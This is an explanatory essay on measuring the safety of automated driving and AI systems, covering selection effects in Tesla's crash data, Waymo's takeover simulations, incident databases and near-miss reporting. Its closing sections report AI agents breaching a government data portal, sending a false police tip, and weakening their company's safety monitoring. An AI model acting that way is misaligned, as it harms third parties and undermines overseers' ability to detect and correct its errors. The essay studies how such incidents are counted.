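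In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) calculated how much of this gap came from where people used Autopilot. In a study that mostly tracked Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven with active safety features alone. A large US study of ordinary drivers had found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

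Suppose Autopilot had no effect on safety. If the freeway crash rate is 1, the two groups would have these rates:

```
Autopilot:           0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
active safety only:  0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

1.07 ÷ 1.71 = 0.63
```

Road type alone would therefore make Autopilot's crash rate look 37% lower, a ratio of 0.63, even if Autopilot prevented no crashes. Tesla's figures give a ratio of 0.57, or a rate 43% lower. Dividing 0.57 by 0.63 gives about 0.9, so after allowing for road type, Autopilot's crash rate was only about 10% lower.

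For each quarter, Goodall adjusted both groups' crash rates to the national mix of roads, with 28% of miles on freeways. In the first quarter of 2021, this raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, but the other group's only from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage that quarter fell from 51% to 22%. The advantage averaged 10% over all 11 quarters, and in two of them Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate.

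The remaining 10% could be a real benefit or more selection. Drivers often turn Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier moments, so the miles on Autopilot may be easier even on the same road. The correction is also rough, because it assumes that the 2.01 ratio holds for Teslas and takes its mileage shares from only 28 cars, driven largely around Boston.

Goodall also found that Tesla owners were older than other drivers, with few in the youngest, most crash-prone group. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment matters for comparisons with the general public but barely affects the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall used the same driver ages for both.

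### Tesla's newer system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets, but the driver still has to watch the road and take over when needed. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) *Q&A* (2026). Tesla has been seeking approval for it across the EU, and in September 2026 it published a safety dashboard that it said it had shared with regulators in April, Reuters reported.

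Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard separates four types of road, which addresses the main problem Goodall found. For major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, it gives these North American figures for January to October 2025:

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
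| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Main road | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Busy local road | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Minor local road | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The manual miles are from Teslas with active safety features. Over all roads, the collision rate was 61% lower with FSD on than in manual driving. If FSD had been used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, the rate would have been 48% lower. Road type therefore explains much less of FSD's advantage than it did of Autopilot's.

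But the dashboard can't separate easy miles from difficult ones on the same type of road. It doesn't adjust its fleet-wide figures for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Tesla acknowledges that these factors could influence when drivers turn FSD on, "introducing potential selection effects", and that its comparisons are not causal estimates.

This selection would have to be strong to explain most of the 45% safety advantage that Tesla reports for FSD on highways. Suppose difficult highway miles are five times as dangerous as easy ones, and make up 5% of FSD miles but 25% of manual miles. FSD would then appear 40% safer even if it had no effect. Selection that strong may be unlikely, but weaker selection by weather, traffic and time of day could add up. The cars may also differ, since the FSD group includes only cars with a recent version of Tesla's hardware,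 while Tesla defines the manual group by the cars' safety features.

### Koopman's criticisms

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor who studies automated vehicles, raised several of these problems about an earlier report. Tesla had claimed in November 2025 that FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the average US vehicle, which is more than 12 years old and often lacks safety features that new cars have. By Tesla's own figures, FSD's advantage over Tesla cars with active safety features was only 1.8 times.

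The comparison with the US average also mixed two definitions of a crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar device deployed, while the US figure included any crash after which a vehicle was towed. Tesla says it chose the US figure because it was the closest match available, and points out that many crashes go unreported to the police. Unreported crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are, which would offset some of the advantage Tesla gets from its narrower definition.

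The 2026 dashboard avoids these problems where it compares FSD with recent Teslas that people drive manually. Koopman's other criticisms still apply, including that drivers use FSD on easier miles. For example, FSD reportedly turns off in sun glare, which makes driving riskier for humans too.

Another possible explanation is that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if FSD was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, while US reporting rules use 30 seconds. Suppose FSD moves into the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and another car hits the Tesla eight seconds later. Tesla would count this as a crash in manual driving. But a longer window would have to nearly double the number of collisions attributed to FSD to close the 48% gap, so this rule alone probably doesn't explain it.

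Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data, because the crash had destroyed the car's equipment. Missing data would lower the count of the worst crashes, but this could happen in either mode, so it would distort the comparison with manual Teslas only if it happened more often in one mode.

Koopman says a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous, and concludes that the 2025 report shows nothing useful about its practical safety. That conclusion seems too strong for the 2026 dashboard. The dashboard is at least moderate evidence that drivers using FSD have fewer major collisions than drivers of similar Teslas on the same types of road, though it is much weaker evidence that FSD caused the difference.

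### How much of the safety comes from the driver?

Even if FSD caused the whole difference, the figures would describe a car with a driver watching. Tesla says on the dashboard that drivers' ability to take over contributes to the low collision rates, and that judging FSD only by how well it carries out maneuvers would be a "fundamental mischaracterization".

With FSD on, there were about 0.2 major collisions per million miles over all roads. What the rate would be without a driver depends on how many collisions drivers prevent:

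| Share of FSD's potential collisions that drivers prevent | Collisions per million miles without a driver |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 2 |
| 99% | 20 |

The rate for manual driving was about 0.5. If drivers prevent more than about 60% of the collisions that FSD would otherwise have, FSD alone would be more dangerous than manual driving. The collision data are compatible with every row of the table.

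Changes over time are somewhat more informative, because an error that matters leads to either a takeover or a possible collision. If both become less common, the system is probably making fewer errors. Tesla reports fewer takeovers, and its major collision rate on busy local roads fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025. This is reasonable evidence that FSD improved on those roads, although drivers may also have stopped taking over for minor annoyances. On highways, the collision rate rose by 17%, but the 2024 data included only 29 such collisions, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

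### No collisions in a million miles

Ordinary drivers in Europe could not yet use FSD when Tesla collected its European data, so the company's trained engineering drivers tested it. They drove about a million miles, and Tesla reports no collisions due to FSD's performance.

A million miles without a collision is too little driving to show that FSD is safe. At the rates the dashboard gives for European owners driving manually, the same distance on the same mix of roads would lead to about one collision, most likely a minor one, so these owners would have none about a third of the time. By the usual statistical limit for zero events, FSD's true rate could be as high as three collisions per million miles, around three times the owners' rate.

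Fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes far more driving. Goodall cites a 2016 estimate by Kalra and Paddock that 100 vehicles would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate matches the US average.

The test drivers also differ from the people who would use FSD. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports that seven traffic-safety researchers examined Tesla's methods. They questioned comparing professionals using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually, since professionals know the system better. All seven said the research gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

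RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says the Dutch regulator also compared FSD test vehicles driven in Europe with recent Teslas without FSD, and ran more than 1,000 tests of its own. The Netherlands approved the system, and seven other EU countries have followed. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that a meeting expected to consider EU-wide approval has moved to December 15.

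Takeovers are more informative than the absence of collisions. Tesla's test drivers repeatedly drove fixed routes with difficult junctions, tram lines and roundabouts in six European cities. Each encounter with a feature such as a traffic light counted as a test, and FSD failed if the driver had to take over to keep the car safe or legal. It failed 2,267 of 233,021 tests, or about 1%. The failure rate was about 7% both at stop signs and where it had to stay out of a bus lane.

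Tesla reports that none of the tests led to a safety-critical event. But if the drivers completed every run, they covered about 14,000 miles, and FSD failed a test about every six miles. One takeover may have counted as several failed tests at the same junction. Many of these failures, such as entering a bus lane, would probably have done no harm.

However, if just one in 1,000 failures would have become a collision, there would have been about two collisions in 14,000 miles, while European Tesla owners had fewer than two per million miles on busy local roads. Tesla chose the routes FSD drove to be difficult, so people would crash more often on them too. Still, the comparison depends so heavily on the assumed share of failures that would become collisions that the absence of collisions is almost no evidence of how FSD would perform alone.

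### Simulating what a takeover prevented

An engineer can estimate what a takeover prevented by simulating the next few seconds without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) used this method for Waymo's self-driving cars in the Phoenix area, most of which had a trained operator behind the wheel at the time. In outline:

1. The car records its surroundings before and after the operator takes over.
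2. A computer recreates the scene and lets the self-driving software continue from the moment of the takeover.
3. It simulates how other road users would have responded.
4. If the simulated car touches something, the engineers add this to the count and estimate how severe the impact would have been.

Over 6.1 million miles, the cars had 18 actual contacts, including minor ones. Simulations estimated that they would have had another 29 if operators had not taken over. The total of 47 is about 2.6 times the number in the collision record.

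The estimate depends heavily on the third step. Suppose an operator brakes because another car is pulling out. In the simulation, the Waymo doesn't brake, so the other driver may have to. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 meters in a second, so whether the simulation shows a crash or a near miss can depend on the other driver's reaction time, which nobody observed.

The software and sensors in the simulation also have to behave as they would have on the road. If the simulated car detects a pedestrian that the real car missed, the error is not counted. Waymo ran the simulations itself, and an outsider would need detailed data from each takeover to check them.

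Driving without a supervisor tests the system more directly, since nobody is in the car to prevent a crash. Koopman cites Waymo's later claim of 79% fewer crashes with airbag deployment than a human benchmark, and considers that benchmark much more nuanced than Tesla's. This is better evidence about unsupervised driving than any of Tesla's figures for FSD, though it applies only to Waymo's cars and the places where they operate. A company can't responsibly collect such data until it has good reason to think its system is safe without a supervisor, so it still needs evidence from takeovers first.

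### Incident databases without exposure

For most other uses of AI, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that people submit, mostly from news reports, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. But it doesn't record how much people used AI. Incidents per use would have fallen by 22% if use had doubled, but risen by 29% if use had grown by a fifth.

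The increase could also come from any other factor in the product. People may have checked AI less carefully, used it for more dangerous tasks, or become more likely to report what went wrong. Because reporting is voluntary, one widely read news story could lead people to report cases they would previously have ignored.

Even for car crashes, researchers disagree about how many go unreported. Tesla cites a US government estimate that people don't report 60% of crashes with only property damage to the police, which would make the true number 2.5 times the reported number. Goodall cites an older estimate of 24%, which would make it 1.3 times the reported number. The share of AI incidents that people report is probably even less certain, since a person harmed by a decision may not know that an AI was involved.

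Adding a denominator would help, but there is more than one to choose from. Suppose a chatbot saves people five minutes per use, and an agent that completes whole projects saves them ten hours:

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 5 |
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 500 |
| Hours of work saved | 83,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents per million hours saved | 120 | 50 |

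The agent is 50 times as dangerous per use but less than half as dangerous per hour of work saved. The per-use rate is more useful for deciding whether to run the agent once, and the per-hour rate is more useful for choosing how to get a large amount of work done.

Knowing the total number of uses would not solve Goodall's problem, because people may use one system for easier tasks than another. Goodall recommends that carmakers record where and when drivers use automation and sample short segments of ordinary trips. An AI company could similarly classify a random sample of uses by task and risk, then calculate a separate incident rate for each kind of use.

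### Recording near misses

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught it or because of luck. The aviation industry has collected reports of near misses for decades. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send them confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. For AI, the OECD distinguishes an "AI incident", which has caused harm, from an "AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to an incident, so a database that uses these definitions can record both.

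Incident counts leave out the errors that people catch, but records of near misses could include them. In the first year of the opening example, people missed 1,000 errors and caught 19,000. If a hospital recorded all 20,000, it would know that its staff catch 95% and could see this share fall before many more patients were harmed.

People won't report every error they catch. If they report 1% of them, the hospital will record 190 near misses and 100 incidents, and it will seem that staff catch only about two thirds of errors. A campaign to encourage reporting could double the number of reported near misses without any change in safety. Checking a random sample of cases, including ones in which nobody noticed a problem, would be more reliable.

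Cars can record some near misses automatically. Tesla's dashboard counts events such as automatic emergency braking, which happened 74% to 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving in North America, depending on the type of road. The researchers who spoke to Reuters considered hard braking a better indicator of danger than honking or using the turn signals, two other behaviors in Tesla's research, but said its relation to crash rates was not well established. Counts of automatic braking also miss some of the errors that drivers catch, because if a driver notices FSD's mistake early and takes over, the car may never need to brake by itself.

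Legal reporting duties generally apply only after harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, with shorter deadlines for deaths and some other cases. This requirement was set to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

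The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a nurse notices that an AI has recommended ten times the right dose and doesn't give it, nobody has to report the error as a serious incident. Reports under these rules may therefore reflect how often supervision fails without measuring how often it is needed.

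### Incidents that nobody noticed at the time

Some errors are found only when someone searches the records, so the incident count also depends on how hard a company looks. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, so its own incident count for the summer would have left out the breach.

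Anthropic reported on October 9 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In July, one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the case took about two months to come to light. The tip would have looked like ordinary spam to the police, and only a search of Anthropic's own records could connect it to an AI error.

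An AI can also interfere with the monitoring that would reveal its errors. ABC News reported that on October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. If agents do this often, the incident count could fall because their behavior has gotten worse.

Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose makes the ones that search thoroughly look worse. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and finds 60 of them, while another has 300 and finds 30. If both disclose everything they find, the second company discloses half as many incidents as the first despite having three times as many.

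A company can estimate how many incidents it has missed by having two teams search the same logs independently. Suppose the first team finds 40 incidents and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of 60. Together the teams found 50, leaving about ten that neither noticed.

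Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It works only if finding an incident in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. If both teams find the obvious cases and overlook the subtle ones, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The company can test for this by hiding some known errors in the logs, including subtle ones, and checking how many each team finds.
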